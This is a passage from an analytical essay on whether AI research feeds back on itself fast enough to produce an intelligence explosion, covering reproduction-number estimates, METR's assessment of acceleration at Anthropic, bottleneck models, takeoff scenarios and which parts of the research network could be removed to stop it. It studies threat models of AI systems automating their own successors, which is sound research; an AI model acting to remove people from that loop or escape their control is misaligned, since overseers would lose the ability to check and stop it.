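Nearly every input is weak. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and they were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical employees each did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this equivalence very unlikely. If the true gain were twofold, the strength of the loop would be about 0.3. For the strength to reach 1 over the same 16 points, the gain would have to be almost twelvefold.

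Even an accurate poll would measure staff productivity, but the condition is about total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect total effort to rise less than staff productivity.

The return to research is no more certain. Its value of 1 assumes that efficiency triples each year, but the published estimates cited for that rate range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. With the other inputs unchanged, the loop's strength would be about 0.5 at 2.5 times a year and about 1.2, above the threshold, at 10 times. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months.

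The value of 6.5 is the best measured, but it depends on the assumption that doubling efficiency is equivalent to doubling training compute. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, better algorithms would add less than expected unless training runs also kept growing.

Cunningham and colleagues give a second estimate of the response of research effort to capability, which is γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI models. Here γ compares the value of a better model with that of running more copies. Earlier work implies that γ lies between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold only if a laboratory spent about half of its research budget on running models, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. No public data exist on the actual share.

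Averages over two years can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each additional point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The current strength could therefore be higher than 0.6. It could also rise above 1 and fall again, which they call a growth spurt, because AI helps with some parts of model training more than others. If two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, making that step free would cut the total cost by only half.

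Given these uncertainties, the calculation is better evidence about which measurements matter than about whether the threshold lies ahead or behind.

### When several laboratories or technologies help one another

A reproduction number for one laboratory leaves out what that laboratory gains from others. Laboratories read each other's papers, use the same software, hire each other's staff and sometimes have access to the same models. Burtsev's matrix can record all of these effects. Each row represents the laboratory that receives a gain, each column represents the laboratory where the gain began, and each entry is the further gain that results, after allowing for the hardening that the receiver faces.

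Take two laboratories, A and B. Each turns a gain of 1 into a further gain of 0.7 for itself and 0.5 for the other:

| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| To B | 0.5 | 0.7 |

On its own, either laboratory would see a gain shrink to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. Together they do better. If A starts with a gain of 1 and B with nothing, the following rounds are:

| Round | A | B | Total |
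|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.07 |

The total grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the rate at which gains grow once their proportions stop changing. Here the proportions settle at an equal gain in each laboratory, so each laboratory's next gain is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times its last. Someone who studied only A would see its gain shrink in the first round and might conclude that nothing was multiplying.

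With more participants, weaker links are enough for gains to multiply. If five laboratories each return 0.7 to themselves, gains multiply when each also passes more than 0.075 to each of the other four.

The members of such a network can be technologies, and none of them has to improve itself directly. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI leads to a 0.8% improvement in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to a 1.5% improvement in AI. A 1% gain in AI then leads, through better chips, to a further 1.2% gain in AI. Mutual acceleration can therefore multiply gains even if no technology in the network reproduces itself and the whole network depends on people to design, build and operate it.

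Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general theory in April 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. It covers any set of stocks that accumulate, such as better algorithms, data, and the computing power used for training, experiments and running models. The theory uses a matrix in which each entry is an elasticity, the percentage by which one stock accumulates faster when another is 1% larger. Progress accelerates without further outside help if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

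The matrix can therefore include the loop in which better models earn the money for more computing power and data. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the revenue growth of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. In the simplest version of the condition, the strengths of the loops add up, so if the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.6, the loops through revenue would need to contribute 0.4. Nobody has measured that contribution. AI companies pay for much of their computing with investors' money, which depends on investors' expectations as well as on how good the models are. Loops through the wider economy are also slower.

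### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on any of these quantities comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

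Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this kind of access "employee-like". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), however, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

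Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers. Readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

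The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit about equally well.

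When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Based on all the evidence it had, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR calculated a similar figure from data in Anthropic's private risk report, where one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

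Bot Mutiny reports that METR credits AI with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a figure METR calls substantially uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher described trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

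The public evidence for an acceleration is fairly good, but the evidence for its cause is much weaker. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's comment thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to explain that change. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount a year later, so Anthropic may simply have made the same training advance later. Epoch AI similarly found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models.

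This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration, which METR attributes partly to factors other than AI. It less clearly explains why the pace stayed high through October 2026. The unreleased models that METR included make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and found that this also matched the scores quite well. Anthropic removed material that included METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continued pace, so outsiders cannot weigh them against these alternatives.

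### What a doubled pace shows about multiplication

Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, a doubled pace would not prove that gains multiply. Suppose growth in staff and computing power would by itself improve models at a pace of 1, and a loop with strength 0.5 then starts up. The pace, G, settles where G = 1 + 0.5G, which gives G = 2. Progress is now twice as fast, with half of it coming from the loop, and it speeds up further only if the outside inputs grow faster or the loop gets stronger. A loop with strength above 1 would also double the pace, but the pace would then keep rising.

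After the change, a weaker loop gives a steeper but roughly straight line, while a stronger one gives a line that keeps bending upwards. Nostalgebraist reads the scores since late 2025 as following a roughly straight line, though a single year of noisy data could hide a gentle bend.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He concludes that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He changes his view of the second only slightly. Progress has roughly doubled without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest predictions of a bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later. On the third step, he thinks some of the faster progress came from AI research having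 become easier, as when developers learned to train reasoning models. Overall, he now expects AI R&D to become fully automated sooner, and thinks it moderately more likely that progress would then keep accelerating.

The assessment is evidence against closure, however. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". This agrees with the results of the removal tests.

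### Cotra's extrapolation and Lambert's losses

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a more dramatic conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She begins by asking how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled.

Progress comes from training compute and from discoveries that make better use of it. Suppose that compute normally supplies a third of the growth and discoveries supply two-thirds. If growth doubles while compute grows as before, discoveries must supply five-thirds of the original growth, which is 2.5 times what they did before. If each supplies half, discoveries must supply 3 times what they did before. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

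Discoveries need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times as much labour, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes outside the company. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put the average speedup from their best internal model at about 12 times. METR treats those polls, which staff answered with emoji on Slack, as very loose evidence.

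The extrapolation then assumes that the acceleration compounds, and Cotra says that on a naive reading this leads to superintelligence within a year.

By Cotra's arithmetic, doubling the pace again, to four times the original, would require discoveries to come 5.5 to 7 times as fast as they originally did and labour to rise to about 30 to 49 times its original level. That is about five times the labour needed for the first doubling, even before ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in March and a twelvefold one in October. If both polls were accurate and the trend continued, another factor of five would take about ten months. The short timeline is therefore not absurd, but the case for it depends heavily on self-reports and on AI's help growing fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

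Lambert expects friction to grow as models and the work of making them become more complex. In Burtsev's terms, the pass-through falls or the hardening rises with every generation, so R falls. Suppose R starts at 1.2 and the pass-through falls by 5% each generation. R is then 1.14, 1.08, 1.03 and 0.98 over the next four generations. A gain grows to about one and a half times its original size and then begins to shrink, even though the loop started above the threshold.

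The gap between staff who feel twelve times as productive and models that improve twice as fast shows that much of the potential gain is already being lost. Lambert's argument depends on these losses growing, and the gap does not show whether they are. METR's work counts somewhat against a large increase so far. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect losses later: AI agents that optimise an algorithm may soon run out of easy improvements.

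Cotra and Lambert agree that the loop exists and that it has sped up research. They disagree about whether R is above 1 and will stay there, and no public measurement yet settles that.

### The data that would settle the number

AI companies could measure most of what is missing. Cunningham and colleagues publish a list of requests, and Burtsev names several similar quantities. The most useful would be:

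- *The training compute of models released since 2024.* With benchmark scores, this would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Estimates at several scales would also show whether new algorithms help only in large training runs.
- *Research spending, divided between staff, data, experiments and running AI models.* With the growth of each, this gives the growth of research effort and so the return to research.
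- *A randomised trial of successive models.* A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with equal computing power, and compare how much their research achieved. This would measure the response of research effort to capability directly.
- *The fate of improvements that AI proposes.* The share that survives testing and ends up in the next model would give an estimate of pass-through, and its trend over several models would test Lambert's argument.
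- *The effect of extra labour and extra computing power, separately and together.* A trial would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
- *How quickly and how completely improvements spread between laboratories.* Without this, the entries off the diagonal of the matrix remain guesses, and several laboratories that each measured a number below 1 could still be multiplying one another's gains.

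Some of these figures already exist. Anthropic let METR see its estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks, but METR could not publish either.

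## What each structure implies for the speed of takeoff

AI R&D still needs people, and nobody has settled whether its gains multiply. It could stop needing people whether or not its gains multiply, so takeoff could follow any of four courses. In the table, a network is closed if it needs only chips, power and money, and open if it also needs people. R, the reproduction number, is above 1 when a small gain in research ability leads to a larger one.

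| Network | R below 1 | R above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A speed-up that fades | Acceleration until people or another outside input run short |
| Closed | Progress without people that still slows | Acceleration up to the limits of generation time, chips and power |

Closure determines whether a shortage of people can hold the process back, and R determines whether the pace keeps rising by itself. The rough estimate of 0.6 for the strength of the loop would put AI R&D in the top left cell in late 2026, but that estimate is uncertain enough that AI R&D could belong in the top right cell instead.

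### A speed-up that fades

In an open network with R below 1, AI speeds up research, but each gain leads to a smaller one. The pace stays high only while staff and computing power keep growing. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot. The robot picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, and then has none left within reach. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms that would take a professional about a week. A better agent can find more improvements and produce another burst of progress, but that burst need not be bigger than the last.

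The work that only people can do also limits how fast an open network can run. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a formula from computer design, Amdahl's law, to scientific progress. If a fraction f of the work runs S times faster and the rest does not change, the whole runs

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, the other ten stay as they were, and the project takes 10.9 days. It runs about nine times faster, and an infinitely fast AI could only raise that to ten.

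Taking over more tasks therefore helps much more than doing the same tasks faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which is how much AI gets done per unit of computing power on tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all. In the example, making AI another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9, while raising its share of the work from 90% to 99% raises the speed-up to about 50. The model assumes that AI's share never reaches 100%, but the ceiling on the overall speed-up is still 100 when people do 1% of the work and 1,000 when they do 0.1%. An open network therefore has no fixed speed limit as long as the human share keeps shrinking.

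Anthropic reported that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). If that 26% took no time and AI gave no help with the rest, Anthropic's R&D would go only 1.35 times as fast. Its staff report much larger gains, so most of AI's help probably comes in work that people still direct closely.

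### When substitution weakens the limit

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same tasks in the same proportions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares it with Gustafson's law, which keeps the time fixed and enlarges the problem. If researchers need ten days to plan and interpret a project however fast the experiments run, they can use those ten days to direct 10,000 experiments instead of 100. The benefit depends on how useful the extra experiments are.

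A laboratory may also be able to replace slow work with more of the fast kind. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them. With the same split of 90% and 10%, and a hundredfold speed-up of the larger part, the overall result could be:

- about 9 times faster, if the two kinds of work can't replace each other;
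- about 63 times faster, if progress is proportional to (fast work)^0.9 × (slow work)^0.1, so that more of one partly makes up for a shortage of the other;
- about 90 times faster, if the fast work can fully replace the slow.

In AI R&D, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on whether many poorly chosen experiments can replace a few well-chosen ones. If they can, the need for people's better judgement about research directions is only a weak bottleneck.

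### Acceleration that runs on outside supplies

An open network with R above 1 speeds up for as long as its supplies keep pace. After that, it can grow only as fast as its scarcest supply, like the lunar factories that waited for parts from Earth. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Data may run short sooner. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, though in mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own checked attempts instead.

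Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the equation C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing without more compute. In that case, an automated laboratory could discover better algorithms but lack the compute to use them.

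Experiments raise a similar problem. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much. Small trials may reveal little about what works at full size, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones in some cases.

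Computing power can also delay the use of a discovery without affecting R. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 100 times as much computing power, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. Hardware never delays a laboratory that has eight times the power it needs at human level, but superintelligence arrives later if the laboratory has only twice what it needs. The actual stock of AI chips is growing much faster than 28% a year, so the scenario probably overstates the delay while that growth continues.

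A closed network faces the same shortages of chips and power, since closure in the table only removes the need for people.

### Progress without people that still slows

Full automation could make research much faster without making it keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. AI agents use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If the agents were as good as expert researchers, they could do the work of 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. The pace of research could jump when such a workforce took over, then fall as good ideas became harder to find.

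To model what happens next, Chan and colleagues let A be the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour, and write

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. Under full automation, labour E grows in proportion to the software level A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), and R is λ/β.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that R is 0.8. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 15% longer than the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, the tenth takes almost 16 months. All ten together take under eight years and make the software about a thousand times better, without any people working on it. A takeoff that slows from the start could therefore still be fast by the standards of most institutions.

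### Growth laws from chemistry

Chemists who study self-copying molecules use a similar equation, dx/dt = kx^q, to distinguish three kinds of growth. Here x is the concentration of the molecule, and the exponent q determines whether doublings get slower or faster. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* credits the equation to Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith.

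| Growth law | Example of q | Doubling times, if the first is one year |
|---|---|---|
| Parabolic | 1/2 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 years |
| Exponential | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 year |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 year |

Parabolic growth is common when strands of genetic material copy themselves without enzymes. As *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold in RNA-like replicator populations* explains, each new strand tends to stick to the strand it was copied from, and neither can be copied while they are joined. If nearly all strands are paired, the number of free strands is proportional to the square root of the total, which gives q = 1/2. Populations of molecules that copy themselves independently grow exponentially, and populations of molecules that speed up one another's copying can grow hyperbolically.

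In the equation for a fully automated laboratory, q is 1 + λ − β, so q is above 1 exactly when R is. The comparison with chemistry suggests that removing one bottleneck can change the growth law as well as the speed. *Exponential self-replication enabled through a fibre elongation/breakage mechanism* (Colomb-Delsuc, Mattia and colleagues, 2015) describes a molecule that stacks into long fibres and copies itself only at their ends. Gentle agitation broke the fibres, which made more ends, and growth became exponential. Clearing a queue of untested ideas might similarly raise a laboratory's R from below 1 to above 1.

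Competition between AI laboratories is also partly comparable to competition between replicating molecules. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* explains that when exponential replicators share one resource, the type with the highest capacity for growth drives out the rest, whereas parabolic replicators can coexist because each type inhibits its own growth as it becomes common. One laboratory's lead over another shrinks if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. But improvements also spread between laboratories, which has no counterpart among molecules.

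The comparison is weakest on measurement, because a chemist can count molecules but ability has no natural unit. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the standard scores for chess players, have risen in roughly a straight line. Since an Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, those odds have risen exponentially. Whether AI progress is "faster than exponential" can therefore depend on the scale used to measure it.

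A smooth equation describes self-copying molecules well because huge numbers of them copy themselves at slightly different moments, whereas frontier models arrive one at a time, months apart.

### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter generations

When q is above 1, the smooth equation makes A infinite by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The equation must therefore stop being accurate before then, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Ord asks what changes once each improvement has to go all the way round the feedback loop.

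Let Tₙ be the time the nth trip takes and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit.

If the times taken by successive trips around the loop add up to infinity, only a finite number of trips fit before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is finite. If the times add up to a finite total, infinitely many trips fit within that time, and their combined gain is infinite unless it has an upper bound.

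A singularity therefore requires generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time for all trips is finite. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large each improvement is. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and even a gain of 1/n on the nth trip is enough for a singularity.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff offered an example in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and itself runs on those computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, by which time the speed is infinite.

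Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the chips. The first three doublings still take three and a half years, but every later one takes three months. After four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed grows sixteenfold a year. This limit prevents a singularity, but growth is still much faster than the original doubling every two years.

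Ord thinks a real explosion might go through similar phases. Progress would be exponential at human speed, then faster than exponential while generation time fell, then exponential at machine speed, and would finally level off. Ord also warns that AI progress could be dangerous without an explosion. If AI only made research ten times faster, society would still have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

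### What delay does to a loop whose gains multiply

Burtsev reaches a similar limit from a different model. When R is above 1, a faster pace of research makes an added gain grow faster, but only up to a rate of

ln(R) / τ,

where τ is the generation time. At that limit, the gain is multiplied by R once per trip. If R is 1.5 and a trip takes half a year, the rate is 0.81 a year and the gain doubles in about ten months, however many chips or researchers the laboratory adds. Cutting the trip to three months would halve the doubling time. So would raising R to 2.25.

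Burtsev also simulated complete takeoffs starting in 2026, assuming that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 with no feedback from AI to research. Burtsev chose that date to fit surveys of experts. In the simulations, human-level AI is halfway to the limit of the current approach, superintelligence is four-fifths of the way, and the generation time is half a year. The scenarios differ only in the research gain, which is the strength of AI's potential help to later research. The column for the highest R follows from Burtsev's formula.

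| Scenario | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak multiplication | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Burtsev presents these figures as illustrations of the model, not forecasts, because there is not yet data to determine the most important inputs. The comparison between rows is more informative than the dates. From the top row to the bottom, the time to human-level AI falls by a factor of about five, and the time from there to superintelligence by a factor of 160. Two people could roughly agree on when human-level AI will arrive and still disagree widely about the speed of takeoff. Feedback also matters when gains never multiply, since smooth scaling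 brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

In further simulations, sharing improvements between laboratories shortened takeoff more than extra research effort did. Three laboratories that shared freely took 2.8 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, although Burtsev set their research effort 20% below normal. Rival blocs that shared less but had research effort 20% above normal reached human-level AI sooner, then took about 4.5 years to reach superintelligence.

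### Loops through software, chips and robots

AI can improve itself through several loops at once, with very different generation times. Ord puts these at seconds for a better harness, months for better pretraining, and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. The last column of the table applies Burtsev's limit to each loop, assuming R is 1.5.

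| Loop | Time for one trip | Fastest growth of an added gain at R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Seconds to days | Very fast, but gains soon run out |
| New model | Three months or more | Fivefold a year |
| Robots that build robots | One year in NASA's lunar design | 50% a year |
| New chip design | About 18 months | 31% a year |
| New chip factory | Several years | 11% a year, if a trip takes four years |
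| New chipmaking technology | Decades | 2% a year, if a trip takes twenty years |

The three months for a new model is the length of a long training run, according to Chan and colleagues, so testing and deployment would add to it. The 18 months for chips comes from Yudkowsky, who used it in 2008 as the interval between Intel's chip generations. The figure for robots is the least certain because it comes from a 1980 design for a factory that nobody has built.

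The fastest loops can't produce a takeoff by themselves. An agent that keeps rewriting its own harness improves only a small part of what makes it good at research, and Ord expects such gains to run out quickly unless the model changes too. Better models may likewise run into a shortage of chips. Progress could then come in steps, with rapid software improvement followed by a wait for hardware.

Robots matter most for the third food set, which contains only raw materials and energy. A network that had to make its own chips could not grow faster than its factories and power stations. Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps design chips and might speed up the robotics needed to automate chip production. They add that hardware still depends on years of manufacturing and construction, so they focus on a software-driven explosion, though they say better hardware could make one more likely.

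### The case for a fast takeoff

Chan and colleagues make the most detailed case for a fast takeoff, which belongs in the bottom right cell. They tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete AI R&D projects that last months, and they take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years. They base the speed of progress after full automation on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of R range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those averages, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

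The estimates of R are uncertain, and for two of the three subfields the 90% intervals extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, which may have made research labour look more productive than it was. But they mostly leave out improvements in post-training, and they count researchers without allowing for the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

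Generation time is a bigger problem for the calculation. By the ninth doubling, software quality would have to double in about 15 days. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, each new model would need to bring six doublings, a 64-fold gain. If each brought only one, quality would double four times a year, one and a half times today's pace. Some improvements don't require a new training run, since a laboratory can make a finished model run more efficiently or continue its post-training. More efficient training would also shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues list these possibilities and say it is unclear how far they can go.

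A fast takeoff is also possible in the top right cell, with people still involved. It would require the human share of the work to shrink quickly, or AI's strengths to substitute well for what people do. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard, or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

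### The case for a slow takeoff

The most serious argument for a slow takeoff accepts that research could be fully automated. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the usual models leave out how far researchers can divide their work. Suppose a line of research has twenty steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before and takes a day however many researchers work on it. The research would take twenty days with either twenty thousand or twenty million automated researchers.

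This argument leads to the bottom left cell. As the workforce grows, λ falls, because extra researchers add less and less. If λ fell from 1.4 to 0.9 while β stayed at 1.01, R would fall from about 1.4 to 0.9 and progress would begin to slow. Chan and colleagues concede that economists have checked these models only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an explosion. But AI could also make each researcher think faster, which would shorten every step that doesn't wait for an experiment. The limit would then depend on how long experiments take.

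Other arguments for a slow takeoff imply that people stay in the network. If agents soon run out of easy improvements, as in the apple-picking model, AI R&D stays in the top left cell. If R rises above 1 but algorithms need ever more computing power, AI R&D moves to the top right cell and then slows to the rate at which companies can build data centres. METR's finding that Anthropic faced no obvious bottleneck over the next year counts against an early slowdown, but it doesn't show what would happen with a workforce a thousand times larger.

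Chan and Trammell thus differ mainly over λ for a very large workforce, which no laboratory has yet been able to measure. The fast case depends equally on the improvement each training run can bring.

Forecasts can also seem to contradict each other when they concern different parts of the table. Cunningham and colleagues cite two forecasts. The first is about closure: in May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. The second is about pace: in August 2025, a group of experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Because they forecast different things, both could be right.

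## Where each structure can be slowed or stopped

Deleting an item and rerunning the algorithm shows whether a network depends on AI, on people or on both, and where someone could break it. A single deletion is enough to stop a network if every part is necessary, but may do almost nothing if every part has a substitute.

### Closed sets with no spare parts

Steel and Hordijk call a closed set irreducible if removing any one of its processes leaves no closed set among the rest. A simple procedure finds one inside a larger network by deleting a process and rerunning the algorithm. If a closed set survives, the procedure continues with that smaller set. Otherwise, it restores the process and tries the next one. Once it has tried every process, the remaining set is irreducible.

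Trying the processes in a different order can produce a different irreducible set, because a network may contain several. One of Steel and Hordijk's examples is a ring of three steps with two versions of each step. Either version of a step makes a catalyst for both versions of the next. A working ring needs one version of each step, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 irreducible sets. A ring of twenty such steps would have more than a million.

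In most networks the irreducible sets differ in size, and finding the smallest can mean searching an enormous number of them. Steel and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The table for AI R&D has only eight processes, so a computer can check all 256 combinations.

The number of irreducible sets is a poor guide to how hard a network is to stop. Deleting both versions of any one step breaks all eight sets in the small ring and all one million in the large one. Another of Steel and Hordijk's examples, adapted from a laboratory experiment, has only six irreducible sets, but breaking them all takes at least five deletions, in part because three of the sets are single processes that sustain themselves.

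In *Autocatalytic sets in E. coli metabolism* (2015), Filipa Sousa, Wim Hordijk, Mike Steel and William Martin deleted catalysts and reactions from the bacterium's metabolic network and examined how much of its closed set survived. They found that different parts of the metabolism depend on one another, especially through the making of cofactors, the small helper molecules that many enzymes need to work. The cell makes many of its cofactors through reactions that need other cofactors, so removing one can delete the reactions that use it, then the reactions that relied on their products.

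A cofactor is a good target because many processes need it and few other molecules can replace it. The research AI would be a good target for the same reasons in a laboratory that ran without people.

### Deleting parts of AI R&D

The table below applies deletion to AI R&D with chips and power supplied from outside. In the second column, people are also supplied from outside. The third column covers a hypothetical case in which AI can do all the work and no people are available.

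| What is deleted | What survives with people | What survives with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or power | Planning and writing code | Nothing |
| Training | Planning, code, experiments and data | Nothing |
| Evaluation and acceptance | Planning, code, experiments, data and training | Nothing |
| The research AI | Everything else, at a slower pace | Nothing |

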